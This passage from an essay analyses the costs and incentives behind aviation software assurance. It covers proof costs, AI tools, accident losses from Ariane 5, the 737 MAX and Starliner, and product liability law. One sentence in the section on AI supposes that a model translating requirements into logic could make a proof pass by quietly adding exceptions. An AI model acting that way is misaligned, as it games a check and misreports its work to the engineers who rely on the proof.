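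Amey also cites the later British analysis of the aircraft's software, which found a tenth as many errors per line in SPARK as in ordinary Ada, and a tenth as many in Ada as in C. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* quotes German's figure of one anomaly per 250 lines of SPARK. Together, these figures imply one per 25 lines of Ada and one per two and a half lines of C. Certified software with that many serious faults could hardly fly, so either most of the anomalies must have been minor or the analysis began before testing. Daniels recalled that it did begin before testing, but Praxis says it followed certification. Different subcontractors also wrote different parts of the software, so the error rates partly reflect differences between firms.

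SPARK probably reduced Lockheed's testing costs, but its share of the 80% reduction is unknown. Chapman also describes a SIL 4 control system project that tried to add SPARK late. The team generated ordinary Ada from a design tool and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, the conversion forced late changes, and the integrated system failed to meet its requirements.

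### The price of a fully proved program

Computer security research offers a check on the cost of applying proof to a whole program. Researchers in Australia proved that seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. A kernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the effort and the dollars per line. The last two columns below convert the effort at the same rates as for Harpia.

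| Work included | Person-years | Klein's dollars per line | Hours per line | Dollars per line at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including research and new tools | 25 | About $700 | 5.2 | $786 |
| Proof of the kernel itself | 12 | Under $350 | 2.5 | $377 |
| Estimate for doing similar work again | 8 | About $230 | 1.7 | $252 |

Klein compares these figures with $1,000 a line for a security evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest level of the international Common Criteria scheme. The team's website, Trustworthy Systems, calls the $1,000 an industry rule of thumb. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the scheme mostly concerns security properties and verification is only one part of an evaluation. EAL6 requires formal methods only down to the design, whereas the seL4 proof extends to the code.

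Proof looks more expensive when compared with avionics projects. Even repeating the seL4 proof would take slightly longer per line than the whole Harpia project did. Analysts comparing code with a formal specification for British military aircraft worked at a similar rate, according to German, covering about five lines a day, or 1.6 hours a line.

A kernel is unusually hard to prove because its parts depend closely on one another, and Klein expects application software to be easier. The seL4 proof also establishes more than a set of unit tests could. Still, these rates help explain why Airbus used proof on parts of its software, and why the savings depend on using the same proof many times.

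Labour was the main expense. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, says the first proof, nearly all written by hand, took more than 20 lines for each line of C. The post estimates that verified software still cost two to three times as much as ordinary low-assurance software, and suggests generating proofs automatically as one way to close the gap.

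### Savings from AI so far

Language models can now write requirements, tests and proofs, but nobody seems to have published the hours an avionics project spent with and without them. The closest thing to a measurement is a six-month trial with the European Space Agency, in which a tool from Xcert drafted requirements for a mission control system. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the tool cut effort by 57%, counting the time people spent reviewing and correcting its work, and produced expert-level output about half the time.

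This figure is more useful than most such figures because it includes review time. But it comes from the company, and it is for a mission control system, which runs on the ground. The saving across a whole project would also be much smaller. If writing requirements takes a tenth of the effort, a 57% saving there reduces the total by less than 6%.

Other figures are closer to advertising. eInfochips' *Automated Test case generation powered by NomAIzo™ AeroAI* claims up to 50% higher productivity in writing DO-178C test cases, with 70% accuracy. A 50% gain would cut the time needed to write the same tests by a third at most. If 70% accuracy means that three tests in ten are wrong, a reviewer has to check all ten to find them, and the company doesn't say whether the productivity figure includes that work. Keysight promises traceable tests in "minutes, not weeks", but that leaves out the time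 an engineer needs to approve them.

The blog post *the algorithm in engineering bay* (2026) gives the most dramatic figure, an 81% cut in engineering hours on a programme to verify software that loads data onto an aircraft. It attributes the figure to the contractor Performance Software, along with 75% fewer staff and a 46% shorter schedule. Together, those two reductions would cut staff time by about 86%, which is roughly consistent with the 81% figure. Without knowing what the company compared the programme with, or which DO-178C objectives it had to meet, an outsider can't tell how much of the saving came from AI.

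The tool qualification rule lets a developer use an unqualified language model as long as someone verifies its output. A person has to read any tests and requirements the model writes, which limits the saving. But a much simpler program can check proofs. A sound checker rejects faulty proofs, so the developer could qualify the checker and leave the model unqualified. AI could therefore reduce the cost of proof more than the cost of tests, though no certified project has yet published such a result.

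Researchers are working on the necessary steps. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave three models plain-English requirements and the matching C code from a set of Lockheed Martin control problems, and used the ESBMC tool for the checking. The smallest model failed every task, and the researchers dropped it. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0, are now far behind the best available, so the experiment is a poor guide to what AI can do today. *AutoFraming* (2026) uses language models to write annotations that state which parts of memory a C function may change, a tedious but necessary part of many proofs.

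A proof checker can't tell whether the property being proved is the right one. The original heading-select requirement was wrong even though experienced engineers had approved it, and an AI model translating it into logic could have made the proof succeed by adding exceptions without flagging them. Rockwell Collins guarded against mistranslation by having two engineers work separately. Two copies of the same AI model might make the same mistake, so a developer would need another source of independence. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) addresses this problem for software written by AI agents. Even if AI wrote every proof for free, a firm following Airbus's method would still pay people to check the contracts and assumptions, search for unreachable code and test how the parts work together.

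## Accident losses compared with assurance costs

Tools, models and proof make assurance cheaper, but they don't explain why firms paid for it before those savings existed. One possible reason is that an accident costs far more. Suppose assurance costs a firm *C* and a disaster would cost it *L*. If the assurance lowers the probability of the disaster by Δ*p*, the firm avoids an average loss of Δ*p* × *L*. The assurance pays for itself if

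Δ*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

### The break-even reduction in risk

Harpia's fly-by-wire software cost about $40.6 million at $150 an hour. If Level A accounts for half of that, *C* is about $20 million. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 cost Boeing close to $20 billion. With those figures,

$20 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

A manufacturer facing a 0.3% chance of such a disaster over an aircraft's lifetime would break even if the Level A work cut that chance to 0.2%.

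This calculation makes assurance look inexpensive because it covers only one system and assumes an enormous loss. *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes a common justification for aviation's reliability targets, which assumes ten systems per aircraft, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If assurance added $20 million per system, the manufacturer and its suppliers would spend $200 million to avoid the same disaster. The table gives the percentage-point reduction in risk that would justify the spending.

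| Added cost of assurance | Loss of $20 billion | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, $20 million | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| Ten systems, $200 million | 1 | 20 | Never pays |
| Fifty systems, $1 billion | 5 | 100 | Never pays |

Harpia probably belongs in one of the right-hand columns. Boeing lost so much because regulators grounded an aircraft it was building in large numbers, and few manufacturers have that much to lose. The firm also pays for assurance years before any accident. At an interest rate of 7%, a $20 billion loss ten years away is worth about $10 billion today, which doubles the thresholds. But a firm that an accident could bankrupt may sensibly pay more than the average loss justifies.

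### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a new European rocket carrying four scientific satellites called Cluster, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software aligned the rocket's navigation unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late, but on Ariane 5 it had no purpose. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the program became too large to convert. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, because the engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup unit could handle. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second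 earlier.

The European Space Agency (ESA, 1996) put the additional cost of making the rocket ready for service at 313 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Replacing the satellites' mission cost another 214 million ECU, according to ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997). The total of 527 million ECU was about $660 million. That conversion assumes that the $360 million Furniss reported in *Flight International* is the same amount as the 288 million ECU in ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996), an earlier estimate of the rocket's share.

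The Independent reported that the rocket and its payload had cost around £500 million and that neither was insured. This figure is the original price of what the explosion destroyed, so adding it to the replacement cost would count some of the loss twice. The total of 527 million ECU excludes the delay to commercial launches, which led the launch company Arianespace to order up to six more Ariane 4 rockets.

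The public paid most of the 313 million ECU. Money already set aside for Ariane 5 covered 124 million, and new contributions by member states covered 105 million. The other 84 million, or about $105 million, came from the contractors and from the income from a commercial payload. Measured against the whole $660 million loss, $20 million of extra assurance would have paid for itself if it had lowered the risk of that loss by 3 percentage points. If the contractors had paid for the assurance and stood to lose at most $105 million, they would have needed a reduction of at least 19 points to break even.

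DO-178 did not apply to Ariane 5, and more MC/DC testing would probably have changed little, because the unit did what its specification required. The project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit with it. DO-178's robustness tests might have caught the problem, since an excessive speed is an obvious abnormal input. Traceability might also have prompted someone to ask why the alignment function ran after lift-off, although the partners had chosen to keep it rather than change software that worked.

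The inquiry found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real navigation units in its full simulations but dropped them in 1992.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

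Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major". Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, explain that this rating allowed one failure per 100,000 flight hours and required software at Level C, two levels below Harpia's. When it chose the rating, Boeing assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and that pilots would react promptly. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it the full distance.

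Boeing did not update its safety assessment to cover the change. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of regulators, the assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, while the certified aircraft used Revision E. Boeing had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each in turn. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots' responses in the accidents did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had some warning of this in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

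The financial loss is better documented than most. Fortune (2020) reports how Boeing's estimate reached about $18 billion by January 2020:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Costs disclosed earlier | 9.0 |
| Further concessions to customers | 2.6 |
| Further deferred production costs | 2.6 |
| Expected cost of restarting production and deliveries | 4.0 |
| Total | 18.2 |

A January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice added a $243.6 million penalty and $500 million for the victims' families, bringing the total to about $18.9 billion. The settlement also included $1.77 billion for airlines, but that probably overlaps with the customer concessions. Boeing (2021) also reported $468 million of abnormal 737 production costs for the last quarter of 2020, but The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020* notes that earlier estimates had already included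 them.

Boeing bore most of these costs, but its customers also lost business while the aircraft were grounded, and Boeing's concessions may not have fully covered those losses. At the end of March 2024, Boeing still had a liability of $1.28 billion to 737 MAX customers. That figure also covered an unrelated accident on an Alaska Airlines 737-9, so not all of it resulted from MCAS.

More work under DO-178C would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. In a mailing-list exchange with Ladkin (2020), another engineer concluded that the MCAS software appeared to have met its requirements, and that those requirements specified unsafe behaviour. Testing against the same requirements at Level A would have confirmed more thoroughly that the software implemented that behaviour.

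A higher hazard rating might have helped in another way, by leading to a safer system design and closer scrutiny. If Boeing had rated the failure as "hazardous", it would have had to show a probability below one in 10 million flight hours, which usually means comparing two sensors. The aircraft already had two, and the corrected MCAS compares them. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian accident report's conclusion that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Hampton and Daniels add that the FAA would not normally have directly joined audits of Level C software from an established supplier.

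Ordinary verification did fail in one related part of the aircraft. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a supplier's software change accidentally limited it to aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's tests missed the mistake, which affected more than 80% of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed. Better requirements-based testing should have caught this. The alert would have made the sensor fault easier to diagnose, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

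### Starliner and the A320 recall

Starliner is a Boeing capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, its clock was off by about 11 hours because the software had read the time from the launch rocket too early. The capsule used too much fuel and could not reach the station. During the flight, engineers found and fixed a second software error that could have caused a collision when the capsule separated from its service module.

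Boeing took a $410 million charge, mainly to repeat the Starliner flight, and bore the cost itself because its NASA contract was fixed-price. Its later losses on Starliner were much larger but came mostly from delays and hardware problems such as faulty valves.

The Boeing mission is the best case for more verification of the DO-178 kind, although the standard does not apply to spacecraft. NASA's review found failures in design, coding and testing, and concluded that Boeing's quality processes should or could have caught the errors. Independent review of the code and tests against each requirement would probably have found at least one of them. Boeing had also tested the mission in segments instead of running it from beginning to end. Ariane 5 had a similar gap in testing, and more testing of Boeing's software alone might not have made up for the missing end-to-end run.

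The Airbus A320 recall began after a JetBlue aircraft suddenly pitched down in flight in October 2025, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent software version. In late November, regulators ordered airlines to correct the problem before further passenger flights. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, and most needed only a return to the previous version, which took a few hours.

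Airbus gave no total cost when it announced the recall. Airlines had to delay or cancel flights and find technicians at short notice. If the labour and disruption cost $10,000 per aircraft, an invented figure, the total for 6,000 aircraft would be $60 million. The previous software version resisted the problem, which suggests that the update weakened some protection against corrupted data. Tests that deliberately corrupt data might have revealed this, but ordinary tests on healthy hardware could all have passed. More DO-178 work would have helped only if the requirements had covered this kind of corruption.

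The last column below gives the reduction in the probability of each loss, in percentage points, that would repay $20 million of additional assurance.

| Event | Cost used | Who bore most of it | Would more DO-178 work have prevented it? | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 flight 501 | $660 million | ESA's member states | Possibly | 3 |
| 737 MAX | $18.9 billion | Boeing | Probably not | 0.1 |
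| Starliner's first flight | $410 million | Boeing | Probably | 5 |
| A320 recall | $60 million (invented) | Airlines and perhaps Airbus | Unclear | 33 |

The largest loss, which makes assurance look cheapest, is also the one that more DO-178 work was least likely to prevent.

### Wrong requirements and wrong code

MCAS fits a pattern that Rushby had described years earlier. Incident reports and anecdotal evidence suggested to him that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* reports a similar pattern in a collection of computer-related airliner incidents. In most of them, the software correctly implemented requirements that proved unsafe in unforeseen circumstances.

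In 1993, for example, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. The requirements were meant to stop reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, from deploying in flight. According to the mailing-list post *A small taste of what we're up against*, this protection delayed them for nine seconds after the aircraft touched down in a strong crosswind. The invented thrust reverser rule used earlier to explain MC/DC has the same weakness. Tests could cover it fully without revealing that, in a crosswind, weight on the wheels is a poor sign that the aircraft has landed.

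The boundary between the two kinds of error isn't always clear. In 2005, a Boeing 777 gave its pilots contradictory airspeed warnings and climbed by itself after a sensor failed. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) attributes this to a flaw that kept the software from rechecking the failed sensor after a restart. The flaw would be a coding error if the requirements called for the check, and a requirements error if they didn't. Rushby also had to rely largely on failures serious enough to produce a public report, because companies keep their internal data private.

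DO-178 may still be useful despite this pattern. According to the same mailing-list post, coding errors cause a much higher proportion of incidents in software that isn't safety-related. DO-178 may remove most coding errors, leaving mainly requirements errors to cause accidents, or avionics firms may employ careful engineers who would remove the coding errors anyway. Either way, a firm that already meets the standard would probably gain more from checking its requirements than from testing its code further.

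### Do the standards prevent accidents?

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* noted in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. The MAX crashes make that record harder to interpret. It arguably still stands if only departures from requirements count as software failures, but that distinction matters little to passengers.

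In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway argue that even a good safety record is weak evidence for the standards. They cite some earlier studies but find little compelling evidence that standards such as DO-178C and IEC 61508 work, and little agreement on what "work" means. Firms that comply may have few accidents because they employ careful engineers, who may also be better at complying. Serious accidents are too rare for most comparisons, and assessors may apply the same standard differently. Several participants at a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

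Rushby offers other explanations for aviation's good record. Investigators study every accident and the industry learns from the results, aircraft designs change slowly, and the few firms involved have long experience. Rushby still thinks DO-178B is probably effective, but worries that outsourcing could remove some of these protections. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* warns that if nobody knows which parts of the standard matter, a firm trying to save money could drop an important one.

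Rushby also makes a rough estimate of what Level A achieves. It separates the chance that software contains a dangerous flaw from the chance that flawed software actually fails:

P(failure) ≤ P(flawed) × P(failure if flawed)

Rushby thinks recent software may fail about once in 10 million flight hours, or more often. The absence of crashes might suggest a rate below one in a billion, but several incidents involved software with far fewer than a billion hours of use. Tests of the complete aircraft may plausibly keep the chance that flawed software fails below one in 1,000 per flight hour. Dividing one in 10 million by one in 1,000 gives about a one in 10,000 chance that Level A software is flawed.

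That estimate can be combined with the break-even rule. Suppose, pessimistically, that any dangerous flaw will eventually cause a $20 billion disaster. Level A work costing $20 million then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a flaw by at least one in 1,000. With Level A, the chance is one in 10,000, so without it the chance would have to be at least 11 in 10,000. This seems quite possible for a large flight control program, but it is a guess, because no public data show the chance with or without Level A.

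### How stock markets react to crashes

Repair bills and compensation don't include the sales a firm loses because customers trust it less. Economists estimate the wider loss with event studies, which compare a firm's share price after an accident with the price expected from general market movements. The difference reflects everything investors expect the accident to cost, including damage to the firm's reputation.

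*Market Forces and Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1986) applied this method to McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the DC-10. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed at Chicago, killing 273 people, and the FAA grounded the type for about five weeks. Chalk found a significant loss in the manufacturer's share value. This is less clear evidence that investors punish the firm at fault, because investigators found that the airline's maintenance had damaged the engine mounting, although they also criticised the design. With a single crash, it is also hard to separate the effect of lost trust from the cost of the grounding.

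Mitchell and Maloney (1989) tested the role of fault more directly in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, using several dozen airline crashes. An airline's shares fell by about 2% on average when it was to blame for the crash, but showed no statistically significant fall when it wasn't. Part of the loss reflected higher insurance premiums, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to lost reputation.

These losses can be small compared with the cost of assurance. For an airline worth $1 billion, a 2% fall in value is $20 million, about the added cost of one Level A program. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) also found that shareholders lost money after serious accidents, but much less than the accidents cost society. Airlines generally buy certified aircraft rather than develop flight control software, so both studies are only indirect evidence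 about the firms that pay for DO-178.

Boeing's share price is a more direct but less controlled example. It fell by 6.6% on the day of the first MAX crash, when news about tariffs was also hurting the market. Boeing and the FAA at first blamed the pilots, and by the beginning of March 2019 the shares had reached a record high. In the two trading days after the second crash they fell by about 11%, cutting the company's value by roughly $27 billion. The different reactions fit Mitchell and Maloney's finding, since the second crash gave investors an obvious reason to suspect the aircraft itself. The difference between the $27 billion and Boeing's later, lower estimate of its direct costs is a poor measure of reputational loss, because investors in March 2019 were guessing how long the grounding would last.

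Boeing minimised what it told pilots about MCAS despite the prospect of such losses. According to Hampton and Daniels, Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, partly because its guarantees to one airline alone could have cost it $400 million if the training were required. With $20 billion at stake, spending $400 million would have paid for itself if the training lowered the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points. Boeing's managers may have believed the risk was already smaller than that, since their safety assessment rated a false activation as no worse than "major".

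## Liability as a reason to pay for assurance

A manufacturer may pay to prevent accidents because people injured by its products, and the families of people killed by them, can sue for damages. This reason could apply even where customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

### The economic model

FindLaw, a legal reference site, sets out the economists' usual model. The full cost of a product is

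production cost + *s* + *r*(*s*) × *L*

where *s* is spending on safety, *r*(*s*) is the chance that the product injures someone after that spending, and *L* is the loss from an injury. A maker that has to pay for the loss keeps adding to *s* until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of expected damages.

In the invented example below, a firm can buy verification in blocks of $5 million.

| Total verification | Expected damages | Saved by the latest block if the firm pays all damages | Saved if it pays half |
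|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | | |
| $5 million | $28 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| $15 million | $16 million | $4 million | $2 million |

A firm that pays all the damages buys two blocks, because the third would cost $5 million and save only $4 million. A firm that pays half the damages buys only one. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a similar model in which the maker and the customer share the loss and either can help prevent the accident. Both spend too little on precautions, because each pays the full cost of its own and gets only part of the benefit.

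Verification can also reduce damages after an accident. US law usually treats a design as defective if a safer one was available at reasonable cost. A software error would normally count as a design defect, since every copy of the program contains it. The requirements, reviews and test results that DO-178C calls for show a court what the engineers considered and checked, but they may also show that the engineers knew about a hazard.

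### Small aircraft and the 1994 Act

American makers of small aircraft offer the best public test of the model, because their liability costs rose steeply and Congress then cut them. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine piston aircraft, Beech, Cessna and Piper, put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built.

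The average new single-engine piston aircraft cost about $112,000 in 1990, so the makers' figure would leave little money for building one. The makers probably averaged it over their more expensive aircraft too. They also wanted Congress to limit lawsuits, and their trade association commissioned the study behind the industry totals.

Much of the cost came from aircraft sold years earlier. The three firms had been in business since 1927 or 1932, and owners could sue over any aircraft still flying. If suits over old aircraft cost a maker $100 million a year, it has to recover $10,000 per aircraft when it sells 10,000 and $100,000 when it sells 1,000, so falling sales can raise the cost per aircraft even if the number of suits stays the same. Better verification of a new design can't prevent a claim over an aircraft from the 1950s, so this part of the cost encouraged makers to leave the market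 rather than spend more on assurance. Cessna and Beech largely stopped making small piston aircraft. Shipments of all small aircraft fell from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, although GAO's experts also blamed recessions, the loss of a tax credit and a plentiful supply of used aircraft.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred suits against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. For a replacement part, the 18 years start at installation. The Act immediately ended makers' liability for about 65% of the fleet. One large maker told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, but that was only 16% of the 1978 figure. GAO's experts gave the Act more credit for the recovery than any other factor. Prices kept rising, by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

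The Act changed makers' costs much more than it changed their incentive to make a new design safe. If a new aircraft flies for 40 years with the same expected damages each year, and the maker discounts them at 7%, about three-quarters of their present value falls in the first 18 years, when the maker can still be sued.

Accident studies give the model little support, but they are weak tests of it. Two studies of the period before the Act found that the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster as liability costs rose about ninefold. But GAO attributes more than two-thirds of small-aircraft accidents to pilot error. If design faults caused 10% of accidents (a made-up figure) and makers prevented half of those accidents, the total would fall by only 5%, which would be hard to see in the trend.

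Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made flying more dangerous. They blame liability for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, and estimate that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% in 1981–2000. The 775% rise in liability expenses that they cite matches the increase from $24 million to $210 million, so it probably comes from the trade association's figures. If recessions and cheap used aircraft caused part of the fall in sales, liability contributed less to the accident rate than they argue.

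Helland and Tabarrok found that aircraft had about 11% fewer accidents once their makers were no longer liable for them. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) puts the reduction in the published version at 13.6%. The finding concerns pilots and owners, who seem to have taken more care when they could no longer sue. For example, they flew much less at night. The makers had settled these designs decades earlier, so the study can't show whether liability had made them spend more on safety.

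Liability may also discourage safer designs. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts find the risks of novel products harder to judge, which gives firms a reason to keep to familiar designs. According to GAO, small-aircraft makers offered few safety advances before the Act. Their association reports that research and development spending rose by more than 150% afterwards, though the growing economy may explain some of that increase.

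### What a certificate is worth in court

In July 2005 David Sikkelee died when a rented Cessna 172 crashed just after take-off in North Carolina. His widow sued Lycoming, the engine's maker, alleging that vibration had loosened the screws holding the carburettor together and let fuel leak out. The FAA had approved the engine's design in 1966 by issuing a type certificate. In 2014 the trial court ruled that the certificate was enough to establish that Lycoming had met the federal standard of care.

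The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed that ruling in 2016. It held that Congress had not meant federal aviation law to displace product liability claims as a whole, so such cases can go ahead under a state's standard of care (Justia's summary, *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corp*, 2016). The judges noted that the statute describes the FAA's rules as "minimum standards" and preserves other legal remedies. Avco (2019), a petition to the Supreme Court by Lycoming's parent company, reprints their reasoning.

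According to Hoffman (2016), the FAA had asked for more protection for manufacturers, arguing that its express approval of a particular design feature should bar any claim that the feature ought to have been different. The trial court sided with Lycoming again in 2017, ruling that the firm could not have changed the design on its own. The appeals court reversed that ruling too, because Lycoming had no clear evidence that the FAA would have refused a change. The agency had earlier let the firm change how it secured the same screws.

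A certificate still helps a manufacturer defend itself against liability claims. In a 1958 case against Beech, the Third Circuit considered each alleged design fault, took the type certificate into account and found no negligence. But in 1964 the same court refused to treat official approval of a propeller system as conclusive. Some states go further and make regulatory compliance a statutory defence.

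Evidence of careful work is also less useful against a claim of strict liability. Under the Pennsylvania law that applied to Lycoming, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took all possible care. A full set of DO-178C records shows that the code met its requirements, but a plaintiff can accept those records and still win by arguing that the requirements were unsafe, as those for MCAS were.

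A firm's records can be used against it, as Lycoming's were. The FAA wrote to Lycoming in 1971 about 16 cases of loose carburettor screws, and had forwarded 45 reports by 1972. Lycoming acknowledged the leaks in a 1973 service bulletin. These documents helped the widow argue that the firm had known of the problem for more than thirty years.

### Airlines, insurers and industrial plants

Passengers on an international flight usually claim first against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, the airline must pay proven damages for death or injury up to about $200,000 per passenger even if it did nothing wrong. Above that limit, it can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The treaty lets the airline seek reimbursement from the manufacturer, and passengers can also sue the manufacturer directly.

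Suppose faulty software causes a crash that kills 100 passengers, and each claim is worth $3 million. The airline owes about $20 million in any case. If the airline proves that the software was the sole cause, the families have to seek the other $280 million from the manufacturer, and the airline can ask the manufacturer to repay the $20 million.

Insurers make most of these payments. The airline's insurer pays the families and takes over the airline's claim against the manufacturer, whose insurer then pays. The manufacturer bears the cost through its premiums and any loss above its cover, which puts it closer to the last column of the earlier table. Verification lowers a manufacturer's premiums only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. DO-178C compliance does little to distinguish them, since nearly every maker of critical airliner software has it.

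IEC 61508 can matter in court even where no law requires an industrial plant to follow it. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the firm took less than reasonable care, and a judge who knows little about shutdown systems needs a measure of what competent engineers do. Expert witnesses can supply one by pointing to a published standard that much of the industry follows. A firm that ignored the standard then has to explain why. Having followed it is a good defence, but not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

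### Does liability add to markets and regulation?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability deserves credit only for safety that customers and regulators would not have secured anyway. In the invented example, suppose the regulator's rules and the fear of losing sales had already led the firm to buy $10 million of verification. Another block of verification would cost more than it saved in damages, so liability would not lead the firm to buy any more.

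Polinsky and Shavell think this describes small aircraft well. The FAA regulates the designs, and buyers who intend to fly an aircraft care about its safety record. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. They also cite a childhood vaccine whose makers faced an average of two suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, although the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Liability also costs more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

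Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a handful of studies with rough data can't show that liability has no effect. Lawsuits also uncover dangers that reporters and regulators then take up, so the effects of liability, regulation and reputation are hard to separate. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear direction.

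In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a reply to their critics, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) say that the critics cite no study in which liability reduced accident rates. They also distrust surveys of executives, because two national surveys in consecutive years in the 1980s gave markedly different results. Still, the interviews are more direct evidence of why firms spend money than accident rates are, because a firm can spend more on safety without any visible effect on accidents.

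The two sides disagree less about aircraft than about other products. Goldberg and Zipursky call aircraft atypical because the technology that keeps them flying also prevents their worst hazard, crashing. They would expect manufacturers to work hard to prevent crashes even without liability. Their argument is a reason not to generalize from aircraft studies to other products, but it supports Polinsky and Shavell's view of aviation.

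### How much of the spending liability explains

The crash with $300 million of damages allows a rough estimate for DO-178C. Suppose the added Level A work costs $20 million and lowers the chance of the crash from 2% to 1%, and the records lower the manufacturer's chance of losing in court from 60% to 40%.

Without the work: 2% × 60% × $300 million = $3.6 million

With the work: 1% × 40% × $300 million = $1.2 million

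The $2.4 million saving would cover 12% of the cost, and insurance would reduce the manufacturer's share of that saving. The saving would cover the whole cost only if damages reached $2.5 billion. The probabilities are guesses, but damages are usually a small part of what a grounded airliner costs its maker. Boeing's 2021 settlement included $500 million for victims' families, less than 3% of the company's losses on the 737 MAX, though the families' own lawsuits cost it more.

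A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky note that liability law plays a larger role in the United States than in other industrialised countries, yet Harpia in Brazil met the same DO-178C objectives as an American firm would. This is only modest evidence, because foreign manufacturers that sell to American airlines can face American lawsuits.

Liability therefore probably explains a small part of what firms spend on DO-178C, perhaps a tenth or so. It may explain more of the spending on IEC 61508. An explosion at a chemical plant can injure neighbours who aren't the firm's customers and so can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger in such cases. There is no public data on what plant owners would spend if nobody could sue them, so any percentage for IEC 61508 would be a guess.

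## Certification as a condition of sale

Firms recover only a small part of what they spend on DO-178C by avoiding lawsuits, and nobody knows how many crashes the work prevents. The need for regulatory approval is a more direct reason to pay. If an avionics firm lacks the required evidence, airlines can't fly an aircraft that depends on its product.

### From the type certificate to the supplier's contract

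In most industries, the developer and the customer decide between themselves whether software is acceptable. Kesseler and van de Sluis (1998) explain in *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* that in civil aviation, a government authority makes the final decision when it certifies the aircraft. They worked at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, which was developing Level A software to pass flight data to cockpit displays.

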